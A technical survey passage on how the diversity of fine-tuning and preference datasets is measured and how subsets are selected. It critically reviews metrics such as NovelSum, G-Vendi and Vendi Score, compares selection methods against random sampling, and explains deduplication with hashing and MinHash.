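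Each correlation below is the average of two coefficients, Pearson's and Spearman's. Pearson's measures how closely the data points follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1.

| Metric | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D (type-token ratio adjusted for length) | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
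| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Total pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Total pairwise Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia (squared distance to cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius (spread along each embedding dimension) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

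The two word-based metrics measure variety only within single examples, so the datasets with one example copied 10,000 times scored highest. The metrics' negative correlations therefore do not show that a varied vocabulary is harmful.

Facility location predicted performance poorly on Qwen, partly because the dataset that produced the best model had the lowest facility-location score. K-Center-Greedy selected that dataset by repeatedly adding the example farthest from those already chosen, so it picked many unusual examples and represented the crowded parts of the pool less well. K-Center-Greedy also had a low facility-location score and a good result on LLaMA, but the correlation there stayed high, probably because the LLaMA experiments, unlike the Qwen ones, included datasets with only one or ten distinct examples.

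There may also be an error in the Qwen scores. A random set of 1,000 distinct examples, each copied ten times, has a higher facility-location score (356,000) than 10,000 distinct random examples (354,000). Additional distinct examples can only improve coverage, so this should almost never happen. The drop from 0.77 to 0.08 is a good reason not to rely on a metric tested on one model, but its exact size is doubtful.

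### How NovelSum works

NovelSum is the metric that Yang and colleagues designed after seeing where the other eleven failed. It gives each example a novelty score and adds up the scores:

novelty(i) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (1 / rankᵢ(j))^α · density(j)^β · d(i, j)

The metric measures the distance d from example i to every other example j, and the proximity weight makes close neighbours count for more. With α = 1, the nearest example has a weight of 1, the second nearest 1/2 and the third 1/3. In a dataset of 10,000, the nearest 100 examples receive over half of the total weight.

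If an example has three neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the plain sum is 1.5 and the weighted sum is 0.2/1 + 0.5/2 + 0.8/3 = 0.72. Replacing the nearest neighbour with an exact copy of the example lowers the plain sum by 13% and the weighted sum by 28%, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance would fall to zero.

The density factor increases distances to examples in crowded parts of the pool. The density of example j is the inverse of its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. If that average is 0.1 for a mathematics problem and 0.4 for a travel question, the mathematics problem is four times as dense. With β = 0.5, distances to it count twice as much as distances to the travel question. Yang and colleagues argue that problems in fields such as mathematics and code can lie close together in embedding space and still contain different information.

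But crowding can also come from poor collection. A pool with thousands of near-duplicates of one question is dense around that question, and NovelSum would give those small distances more weight. If an example has ten exact copies in the pool, its average distance to its nearest neighbors is zero, so its density is infinite. The metric therefore needs a pool with duplicates already removed.

### How much the 0.97 shows

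Datasets with copied examples account for much of the performance range that NovelSum had to predict. The itemized LLaMA runs add up to 50, not 53, and 24 of them used copied examples. Datasets with 100 distinct examples had an average NovelSum score of 0.461, and the models trained on them scored −1.35. Random samples of the pool had an average NovelSum score of 0.675, and the models trained on them scored 1.20. Copying 100 examples 100 times each and training for three epochs repeats each example 300 times. A metric that predicts this failure is detecting heavy repetition, which a count of distinct prompts would also detect.

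The 50 runs also come from only 20 recipes, most of them repeated three times. As with labels on the same prompt, the repeats are less informative than independent datasets would be. The models trained on Alpaca and Dolly may also have scored lower because of worse answers in the data rather than less diversity.

The hardest and most useful comparison is between different selections from the same pool:

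| Selection method | LLaMA: NovelSum | LLaMA: performance | Qwen: NovelSum | Qwen: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draws from k-means clusters | 0.693 | 1.32 | 0.440 | 1.06 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 0.687 | 1.31 | 0.505 | 1.45 |
| Random | 0.675 | 1.20 | 0.408 | 0.87 |
| Maximum facility location | 0.673 | 1.25 | 0.403 | 1.23 |
| Rejecting similar examples | 0.671 | 1.05 | 0.495 | 1.35 |

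The rank correlation across these five methods is 0.9 for LLaMA and 0.7 for Qwen. On Qwen, maximum facility location was ranked last by NovelSum but performed third best. These results are encouraging, but five methods are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The differences in performance are also small, with MT-Bench scores for LLaMA between 6.17 and 6.33 out of 10.

NovelSum is sensitive to its two exponents. These are the LLaMA correlations with one exponent changed at a time:

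| α | β | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

With β = 1, NovelSum does no better than the total pairwise cosine distance. The default exponents may work well partly because of the datasets used, since the ablation and the main result used the same ones. The 0.90 correlation on Qwen is better evidence that the exponents work on other models, but it comes from the same pool and nearly the same selection methods. Removing the density factor lowers the correlation only to 0.91, still above every older metric, so most of the advantage comes from the proximity weight.

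Both benchmarks measure general conversation and use GPT-4 as the judge. Yang and colleagues did not test models with more than eight billion parameters or narrower tasks such as information extraction.

NovelSelect repeatedly adds the example with the highest novelty, to test whether deliberately raising NovelSum improves a model. The resulting LLaMA datasets reached a NovelSum score of 0.762. Models trained on them scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, against 6.33 for the best older method, and their AlpacaEval win rate was 78.1%, against 75.9%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that NovelSum in particular explains the gain, because the same datasets also had the highest scores on six other metrics, including mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score. Their cluster entropy, however, was lower than that of random samples. Greater distances between examples could therefore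 explain the gain without NovelSum's specific weights.

Average scores may also understate the benefit of diversity. Bukharin and colleagues compared datasets selected for answer quality alone with ones selected for both quality and facility location. Adding facility location raised the average reward score by 1.5% and the score on each model's worst tenth of prompts by 5.2%.

### Comparing gradients instead of text

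Two mathematics problems can have similar stories but need different solutions, or the reverse. Embeddings may capture the story better than the solution. Gradient-based metrics instead compare how each example would change a model.

The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number per model weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If training takes a small step on example z, the improvement on another example z′ is roughly proportional to

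∇loss(z) · ∇loss(z′)

Training on examples with similar gradients therefore changes the model in similar ways, at least for a small step. Wang and colleagues used Llama-7B gradients to compute their log-determinant distance for nine instruction datasets, most with 50,000 examples. The distance is smaller for more diverse datasets, and its correlation with AlpacaEval performance was −0.85, so more diverse datasets tended to do better. Distances based on embeddings were not useful predictors.

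The answers in those nine datasets also differed, and some came from much stronger models. Choosing the 10,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, rather than choosing at random, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 18% to 39%. Answer length and quality could therefore account for part of the −0.85.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) controlled for this better in *Prismatic Synthesis*. They had one model generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, and another 1.5 million examples of natural language inference. They drew 300 subsets from these pools, with fixed sizes but different diversity. They trained a model on each subset and tested it on seven benchmarks per field that differed from the data used to seed the pool.

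Their metric, G-Vendi, uses a small model with half a billion parameters to compute a gradient for every example. It scales each gradient to length 1, so that examples with a large loss do not dominate, and compresses it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves similarities. G-Vendi is the Vendi Score of the results. The rank correlations with performance at the largest scale were:

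| Metric | Mathematics | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token entropy | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mean pairwise distance of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills named by a language model | 0.81 | – |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The gap between G-Vendi and the embedding version is wider in mathematics, where topic and method are easier to separate. Jung and colleagues demonstrated this with two sets of generated problems. One started from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, such as a description of a particular kind of person, to vary the wording and setting. The other started from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 training examples from each, the results were:

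| | Varied reasoning | Varied personas |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on new benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |

The embedding metric ranked the worse dataset higher. A team could raise its dataset's embedding diversity by asking a model to write the same few problems in thousands of settings, but gain little from it.

Small diverse datasets often beat less diverse ones ten times their size on the new benchmarks. On test problems similar to the seed data, size mattered more and diversity correlated less with performance. The Flan Collection similarly found that adding training tasks kept improving performance on held-out tasks long after it had stopped helping on tasks included in training.

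G-Vendi depends somewhat on the model that supplies the gradients. In subsets of 10,000 mathematics problems, two instruction-tuned models gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.91, but a base model gave 0.77. The answers also affect the gradients, so G-Vendi measures the diversity of whole examples rather than prompts. Wrong answers might produce unusual gradients, and the controlled results do not show how the metric behaves when datasets differ in quality.

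Jung and colleagues also used gradients to generate new data, keeping only examples that fell into sparsely filled gradient clusters. Performance kept improving beyond 100,000 examples, whereas with ordinary and persona-based generation it levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000. Like the NovelSelect results, this supports using the metric as a target as well as a predictor.

### Varying tags and tokens at a fixed size

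Lu and colleagues tested tag coverage on subsets of 6,000 examples, with an average of five tags per example. MT-Bench performance rose with coverage overall but was roughly flat between 50% and 90%. A random subset already covered 71.9% of the tags and performed about as well as a selected subset with 70%. Tag coverage would therefore have helped little in predicting performance over most of the range a team would meet in practice.

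#InsTag's best-known result combines coverage with complexity, measured as the average number of tags per query. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 6,000 examples, which covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags each, scored 6.44 on MT-Bench. Vicuna, trained on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39. In a separate test at full coverage, performance generally rose with the number of tags per query, so the result cannot be credited to coverage alone.

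Li and colleagues varied the diversity of clusters, tags and tokens separately, in the prompts and in the answers. The figures below are the changes in the fitted score from the least to the most diverse selection. A score of 50 means the model performs as well as one trained on 10,000 random examples.

| What varied | Prompts, 10,000 examples | Prompts, 30,000 examples | Answers, 10,000 examples | Answers, 30,000 examples |
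|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Li and colleagues found that performance improved when answers had more varied tokens but fell when prompts did. They suggest that SFT trains directly on the answer's tokens, while prompts may need recurring patterns for the model to learn from. The advantage for answers remained when they held answer length near 500 tokens, an important check because average answer length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance, higher than any diversity metric they tried. For prompts, the best metric had a correlation of only 0.42.

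The token result is somewhat fragile. The clear positive relationship disappeared when the team counted whole words instead of the model's tokens, which is surprising if varied vocabulary helps. The model that judged the results had also written all the training answers, so it may have favoured models that imitated its style more closely.

### Whether a good predictor measures diversity

A metric can predict performance because it picks up something other than diversity, such as answer length. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 21 metrics without training any models. They built sequences of five datasets in which only one property changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items were split between them, or how different the categories were. Each dataset had 10,000 items, either simulated points or sentences from Wikipedia.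 A good metric should rank the datasets in each sequence in order of diversity.

Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on real sentences. Graph Entropy, a metric that builds a graph from the embeddings, had the highest correlation on real text at 0.88, followed by cluster inertia at 0.85, average nearest-neighbour distance at 0.82 and the Vendi Score at 0.77. No metric responded to just one of the three properties. Changing the embedding model also changed some results considerably, so a team should test a metric with the embeddings it plans to use.

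Su and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance was among the best metrics for detecting more categories, but in the datasets of Yang and colleagues, adding a single copy of each example makes it useless. These findings are compatible because Su and colleagues built their sequences from sampled sentences and did not vary the number of copies. Removing exact duplicates before computing a metric would avoid the problem.

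In *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025) found a small counterexample. They trained BERT, an older language model, to classify texts using 500 examples at a time, and accuracy tended to fall as the Vendi Score rose. Datasets of outlying examples had an average Vendi Score of 1.160 and an accuracy of 83.2%, against 1.151 and 84.5% for random datasets. These differences are tiny, and the task is very different from instruction following. Still, the result suggests that a spread-based metric can fail by rewarding outliers that represent the rest of the data poorly.

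### Metrics for preference data

The evidence is weaker for preference data. The n-gram formula from the HH-RLHF experiments predicted the scores of assistants trained on ranked answers, but only within one collection. Wang and colleagues computed their gradient-based distance for four preference datasets and found them more diverse overall than the instruction datasets. That difference may partly reflect the different loss, because for preference pairs they took the gradient of the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. They did not train models on the preference data to test whether the distance predicted performance.

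Shen and colleagues compared preference datasets by size, label noise and the similarity of paired answers, but did not measure prompt diversity. On RewardBench, a test suite for reward models, UltraFeedback did best on chat at every size they tried, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 SafeRLHF examples beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A single diversity score could not predict this pattern because it does not show which tasks a dataset covers. Even when prompts score high on diversity, the answers may contain shortcuts, such as the length and style cues that misled Li, Sun and Deng's judge.

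## Choosing a subset by coverage, difficulty or chance

A correlation between diversity and performance is more convincing if choosing data for its diversity also improves the model, as it did with NovelSelect. Researchers test a selection rule by using it to pick a small share of a large pool of examples, then fine-tuning a model on that share. They compare the result with training on a random share of the same size, to measure what the rule adds, and usually with training on the whole pool, to measure the effect of discarding the rest. Most rules favour examples that seem difficult, have good answers, or differ from one another.

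### Why random selection is hard to beat

A random subset has roughly the same mix of examples as its pool. If a tenth of a pool of 50,000 examples is about mathematics, a random 500 will contain about 50 mathematics examples, give or take seven. A rule that takes the 500 highest-scoring examples could fill the subset with a single kind. Random selection is less reliable for rare kinds. A kind with 50 examples in the pool has about a 60% chance of being absent from a random 500.

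Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They chose 10,000 examples with each method, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them, and averaged the scores on several benchmarks. They also trained on five random draws from each dataset.

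Four of the methods rank examples one at a time. LESS ranks examples higher when their gradients resemble those of a target sample. IFD (instruction-following difficulty) ranks them higher when the prompt does little to help the model predict the answer. SelectIT uses a model's own quality ratings, and the fourth method uses cross-entropy, the total surprise of the text. The other two methods select for variety. DiverseEvol adds examples far from those already chosen, and ZIP adds examples that make the whole set harder to compress.

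Each method has four results, one for each combination of two models and two pools. In each, a method no different from random selection would score above all five random draws one time in six, and below all five just as often.

| Type of method | Results | Above the best random draw | Below the worst random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by quality or difficulty | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| Aiming for variety | 8 | 4 | 1 |

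Ranking examples one at a time often did worse than random selection. Methods that select for variety look better, but the evidence is only eight results from two methods. Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their test could hardly have detected a difference. It apparently pooled benchmark scores ranging from about 30 to over 80, and that much variation would hide a gap of one or two points between methods.

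Another experiment supports the idea that the ranking methods failed because they lost coverage. Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples within each cluster rather than overall. This raised six of the eight averages, by up to 4.9 points, but none reached the average of the random draws.

Training on a random 1% of OpenHermes gave Llama about 70% of the improvement it got from the full dataset, and gave Qwen about 76%, so the discarded 99% still had some value.

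Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, reached a similar conclusion on smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, with the older LLaMA-7B. The best method changed with the budget. On Dolly, the Cherry method, which also uses IFD, was the best at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tests that included MMLU.

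Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that training on all of Dolly cost $5.20 in rented computing, while selecting a subset cost about $10 with one method and $32 with Cherry. But the scores carried some information. Models trained on random examples drawn only from those that no method had selected did worse than the others in most tests.

### Divergence from the pool

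Pandia and colleagues measured coverage directly, to test whether it explains the strength of random selection. They began with five difficulty scores:

- Perplexity is how surprising the model finds the correct answer.
- Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the epochs of training. Low confidence counts as difficult.
- Variability is how much that probability changes between epochs.
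- Variance of gradients (VoG) is how much an example's gradients change during training.
- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) is how much the prompt helps to predict the answer. It requires two trained models, one of which sees only blank prompts.

One study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Among the difficulty scores, variability worked best on one dataset and variance of gradients (VoG) on the other two, for both models.

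Their measure of coverage is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pool's cluster shares, Pⱼ, and the subset's, Qⱼ. If Mⱼ is the average of the two, it is

JSD = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ / Mⱼ)

Suppose a pool is half cooking questions and half tax questions. A subset with the same mix has a divergence of 0. With natural logarithms, a subset that is 80% cooking has a divergence of 0.05, and one that is all cooking has 0.22.

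Random subsets had the lowest average divergence from the pool for both models, on every dataset and at every size. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that resembled the pool more closely tended to produce more accurate models.

However, these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. A subset that contains 75% of the pool cannot differ much from it, and it also gives the model more training examples. Larger subsets would therefore probably have lower divergence and higher accuracy even if coverage had no effect. Correlations among subsets of the same size would be better evidence. This is another reason to leave the question of cause open, as Pandia and colleagues do.

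They also tested coverage as a selection rule. To choose 2,500 examples, they divided the pool into 2,500 clusters and drew one example at random from each. On the three question datasets, this was about as good as random selection, and accuracy rose more steadily as the subset grew. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster, instead of a random one, did not help and lowered accuracy at small sizes. D² Pruning, an existing method that balances difficulty and diversity, was worse than random selection at small sizes on two of the three datasets.

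Drawing one example per cluster gives a subset with a larger share of rare kinds than the pool, because a cluster of five examples gets the same weight as a cluster of fifty. A random draw roughly keeps the pool's proportions but misses some clusters. If 50,000 examples formed 2,500 clusters of 20, a random 5% would miss about 36% of the clusters. Missing them should matter little in a uniform pool and more in a mixed one.

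### Results on a mixed pool

Pandia and colleagues therefore trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which covers many domains. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the HumanEval score is the share of programming problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Selection rule | MMLU, 5% | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 5% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
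| VoG | 59.6 | 61.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.8 | 61.9 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity | 61.0 | 61.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Confidence | 61.6 | 62.1 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Random | 61.2 | 61.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 62.6 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

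Selecting one example per cluster, for 5% of the data, gave a higher MMLU score than random selection or the full set. The margins are small, though, and MMLU seems to barely depend on this data, because 500 random examples gave 60.9, 1.3 points below the full set. On BBH, one example per cluster tied with random selection at 5% and scored slightly lower at 15%.

HumanEval scores varied much more with the choice of data. Choosing one example per cluster scored 4.7 points below random selection at 5% of the data but above it from 10% onwards. The score for random selection fell from 36.5 at 5% to 31.1 at 10%, so chance can probably change this score by several points. No subset came close to the full set's 45.9. Even 12,500 well-spread examples scored 5.7 points lower, which suggests that programming needed more examples as well as good coverage.

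Selecting by difficulty did much worse than random selection at the smallest subset size. The model trained on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for a random 500. Such a large drop may mean that the model stopped giving answers in the expected form, rather than that it lost the ability to solve the problems.

Four of the five difficulty scores require training on the full dataset first, and PVI requires training on it twice. A team that has already trained on everything has little reason to look for a smaller subset, unless it can reuse the selection for other models. Clustering requires only one pass over the data and no training.

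### Combining quality with diversity

A random subset tends to share its pool's faults as well as its coverage. If a third of the pool's answers are wrong, about a third of the subset's answers will be wrong too. Several methods therefore combine a quality score with a diversity rule.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, introduced a selection method called DEITA. They had ChatGPT rewrite 2,000 examples into versions with increasingly complex prompts or increasingly good answers, and then rank the versions. They used the rankings to train one model to score complexity and another to score quality. DEITA multiplies an example's two scores, sorts the pool by the product, and goes down the list, skipping any example too similar to one already selected. The paper gives the threshold as a maximum distance of 0.9 from the nearest selected example, but that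 would favour near-duplicates, so 0.9 must be a maximum similarity.

A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench when trained on 6,000 examples that DEITA selected from a pool of about 300,000, and 5.84 when the 6,000 were chosen at random. Selecting by quality scores alone raised the MT-Bench result by 0.74 points in a second, poorer pool and by 0.35 in the first. This would be expected if a random sample has the same faults as its pool.

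The evidence for the similarity filter is weaker. In a separate test on the poorer pool, the filtered set scored 4.68 and a random set scored 4.34. But Liu and colleagues sorted the pool by quality before filtering, so the filter was not the only difference. Elsewhere in the paper, another random set from the same pool scored 4.93, higher than the filtered set.

Performance also rose and then fell as DEITA selected more examples. DEITA takes the best-scoring examples first, so a larger selection has a lower average score. The fall therefore does not show that adding more examples of equal quality would reduce performance.

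In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, DEITA was the only one of four methods that consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval. It was also the only one with a diversity rule in the final selection, but its complexity and quality scores could equally explain the result.

Bukharin and colleagues separated the two ingredients more clearly with a method called QDIT. At each step, they add the example a with the highest value of

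(1 − α) · d(a | A) + α · q(a)

where d(a | A) is how much a would increase the facility location score of the current subset A, q(a) is its quality score, and α sets the balance. With α = 1 only quality counts. They mostly used 0.7. These are LLaMA-7B's average scores on six benchmarks:

| Pool | Selected | Random | Quality only | Quality and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 10,000 | 50.84 | 50.17 | 52.05 |
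| LMSYS-Chat | 10,000 | 51.01 | 50.46 | 52.00 |
| Mixture of three datasets | 10,000 | 49.12 | 51.49 | 51.96 |
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 52.18 | 49.64 | 51.44 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | 47.41 | 50.62 | 49.90 |

Selecting for quality alone did worse than random selection on three of the five pools, but adding coverage made it better than random on four. On UltraChat, quality-only selection lowered the score on the reading test DROP from 26.2 to 17.0, and adding coverage brought it back to 26.7. The quality score had probably excluded examples that DROP depended on.

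Bukharin and colleagues also tried taking an equal number of the best examples from each cluster. On UltraChat, this did slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the hardest prompts. They point out that some clusters contain only poor examples, so taking equal numbers puts some of those in the subset. A similar rule worked better on Tülu 3, possibly because that pool is more carefully curated.

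Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, scored candidate examples without training a model. They put each candidate into the prompt as a demonstration and measured how much easier it made related problems picked from different clusters. They then took the most helpful candidates, skipping any too similar to those already chosen. They compared models trained on these subsets with one trained on the full dataset, using a winning score that is 1 when wins and losses are equal.

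| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the data | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.215 | 1.169 |
| Without clustering the related problems | 1.140 | 1.132 |
| Without skipping similar examples | 1.155 | 1.154 |
| IFD alone | 1.198 | 1.186 |

Both diversity steps helped, but only one of them, skipping similar examples, directly controls the variety of the training data. Without that step, the gain over the full dataset shrank by 28% on Alpaca-GPT4 and 9% on WizardLM. Performance on Alpaca-GPT4 peaked at 15% of the data and was slightly lower at 20%.

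IFD did almost as well as the full method on one dataset and better on the other, although it was among the worst methods in the experiments by Xia and colleagues. This may be because Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM each come from a single generation process, so choosing the hardest examples loses less coverage than it would in a pool of 16 sources.

Han and Huang compared their method with random selection only on medical data, where their method did much better. Trained on 30% of the data, Llama scored 46.0% on the MedQA exam with their selection and 29.5% with random selection. The random-selection score is suspiciously low, since guessing among four options would give 25% and training on the full dataset gave 44.2%. That run may have failed for some reason other than which examples were selected.

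### Quality scores and answer length

Some scores that seem to measure quality or difficulty mostly reflect length. Xia and colleagues found that the prompts IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. When Liu and colleagues selected examples with high perplexity, the resulting MT-Bench score was 4.06, far below that of random selection, because those examples tended to have very short answers.

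Deliberately selecting for length worked better. Xia and colleagues clustered each pool and chose examples by token length within each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size, so the subset kept the pool's mix of topics. Llama averaged 56.2 with the OpenHermes subset and 55.5 with the WildChat subset, higher than with any other method or random draw. Qwen's results stayed within the range of the random draws, so the method may help only weaker models.

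Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple properties of an example: its length, the ratio of answer length to prompt length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity of prompt and answer. They sorted two datasets by each property, split them into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained two recent models on each part. Judged by how well the models predicted validation answers, a high ratio of answer length to prompt length was the most reliable sign of useful data. Scores from a judge model overlapped too much to separate the parts clearly, and each run used a single random seed.

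Similarity between prompt and answer seemed useful on one dataset, but on the other, the middle third by similarity did best. That third contained 49% of the examples with the highest ratios, and its advantage disappeared once Necula and colleagues removed those examples.

Selecting examples with a high ratio may work because models learn mainly from the answers, and these examples contain more answer text. In the FLAN data, the median example in the top third had 44 prompt tokens and about 25 answer tokens, against 114 and 3 in the rest. Judging by these medians, the top third had more than ten times as many answer tokens for the same total number of tokens. Selection also changes the mix of tasks, since examples with high ratios call for stories, reviews or questions, while those with low ratios often call for a one-word label. A team that kept only high ratios could lose coverage of classification,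 which the study did not test.

### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

Diversity can also come from the solutions rather than the prompts. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected correct solutions by their sequence of reasoning steps. They turned each solution into a list of numbers describing the kinds of step and their order. They then chose two equally large sets of solutions from the same pool, one with varied sequences and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on each set and gave both models the same reinforcement learning.

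On puzzle types absent from fine-tuning, the model trained on varied routes solved 16.9 percentage points more problems than the comparison model in at least one of eight attempts. Across all the puzzles, it solved 1,133 that the comparison model missed and missed 53 that the comparison model solved. Reinforcement learning covered every puzzle type, so the test does not show generalization to tasks absent from all training. Developers should also expect a smaller gap, because Zhang, Wu and Li made the comparison set unusually uniform.

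Their comparison with random selection is more relevant in practice. On each of three public collections of solutions, selecting for varied routes gave a higher average score than random selection and four other baselines, with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%. Selecting from about 2.1 million solutions took three hours on ordinary processors, without running a language model.

Their explanation is that a model trained on varied solutions can solve more problems, so it fails every attempt, and learns nothing, on fewer of them. Before reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on varied solutions solved 54.7% of 64 mathematics problems in some but not all of eight attempts, compared with 46.9% for a model fine-tuned on similar solutions. The difference is only five problems, so it supports the explanation weakly.

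### Known targets and preference data

Matching the pool makes sense only if the pool resembles what users will ask. A team with a sample of real requests can select toward that sample instead. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) does this by training a model briefly on the target sample and selecting the pool examples on which its performance changes most. This avoids testing every candidate separately. It works because, for a small training step, training on x improves performance on z about as much as training on z improves performance on x, as both effects depend on the same product of gradients. In one version, only half of the subset is selected this way, and the other half is drawn at random to keep the subset diverse. In most of the paper's experiments, models trained on the selected data predicted answers from the target distribution better than models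 trained on data chosen by existing methods.

It is hard to say which targeted method is best. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), earlier studies differ in how they represent examples and measure similarity, which pool they select from and how many examples they choose, so their results are not directly comparable.

Selection rules for preference data have developed separately from those for instruction data. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) proposes keeping prompts whose answers are all good and close in quality, on the grounds that models learn little from obvious preferences. This rule selects for difficulty and answer quality but does nothing to preserve the range of prompts. It could therefore reduce coverage, as has happened with instruction data, particularly if some tasks rarely produce answers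 of similar quality.

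## Audits of existing datasets for duplicates and repeated topics

A subset can only be as varied as the pool it is drawn from, and pools of instruction and preference data often contain the same prompt many times. Auditors count duplicates, sort prompts by task and check whether datasets share sources. Their counts depend heavily on how they define a duplicate.

### Exact matching

A program first normalizes each text, for example by lowercasing it and collapsing repeated spaces. It then computes a hash of each text and keeps one example per hash. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for different texts. This method takes little compute even for millions of examples, but it misses any copy with even one changed word.

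The result also depends on which fields go into the hash. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, hashes the instruction and answer together for SFT data, and the prompt and both ranked answers for preference data. A prompt that appears with forty different pairs of answers therefore survives forty times. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) merged five preference datasets, hashed only the prompt, and kept the copy whose preferred answer had the highest reward score. This leaves one copy of each prompt, but discards answers that might have been useful, as extra answers were in the HH-RLHF experiments.

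### MinHash and banding

MinHash finds texts that share most of their wording. It cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words or characters. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the total number of distinct shingles across both texts.

The problem "Sara has 12 apples and gives 5 of them to Tom. How many apples does Sara have left?" and a copy with 7 in place of 5 each have 16 three-word shingles. The new number changes three of them, so the two problems share 13 of 19 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.68. With single words as shingles, they share 15 of 17, a similarity of 0.88.

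A million prompts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids most of the comparisons:

1. It applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and records the smallest value. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, s.
2. It repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, so that 100 numbers represent each text.
3. It splits the 100 numbers into b bands of r numbers each.
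4. It marks two texts as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band.

Two texts agree on a whole band with probability s^r, so the chance of catching a pair is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 and a similarity of 0.8, s^r is 0.328. The probability that all 20 bands fail to match is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the method catches 99.96% of such pairs. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text for pretraining, uses 14 bands of 8, which is stricter.

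| Similarity | Caught with 20 bands of 5 | Caught with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |

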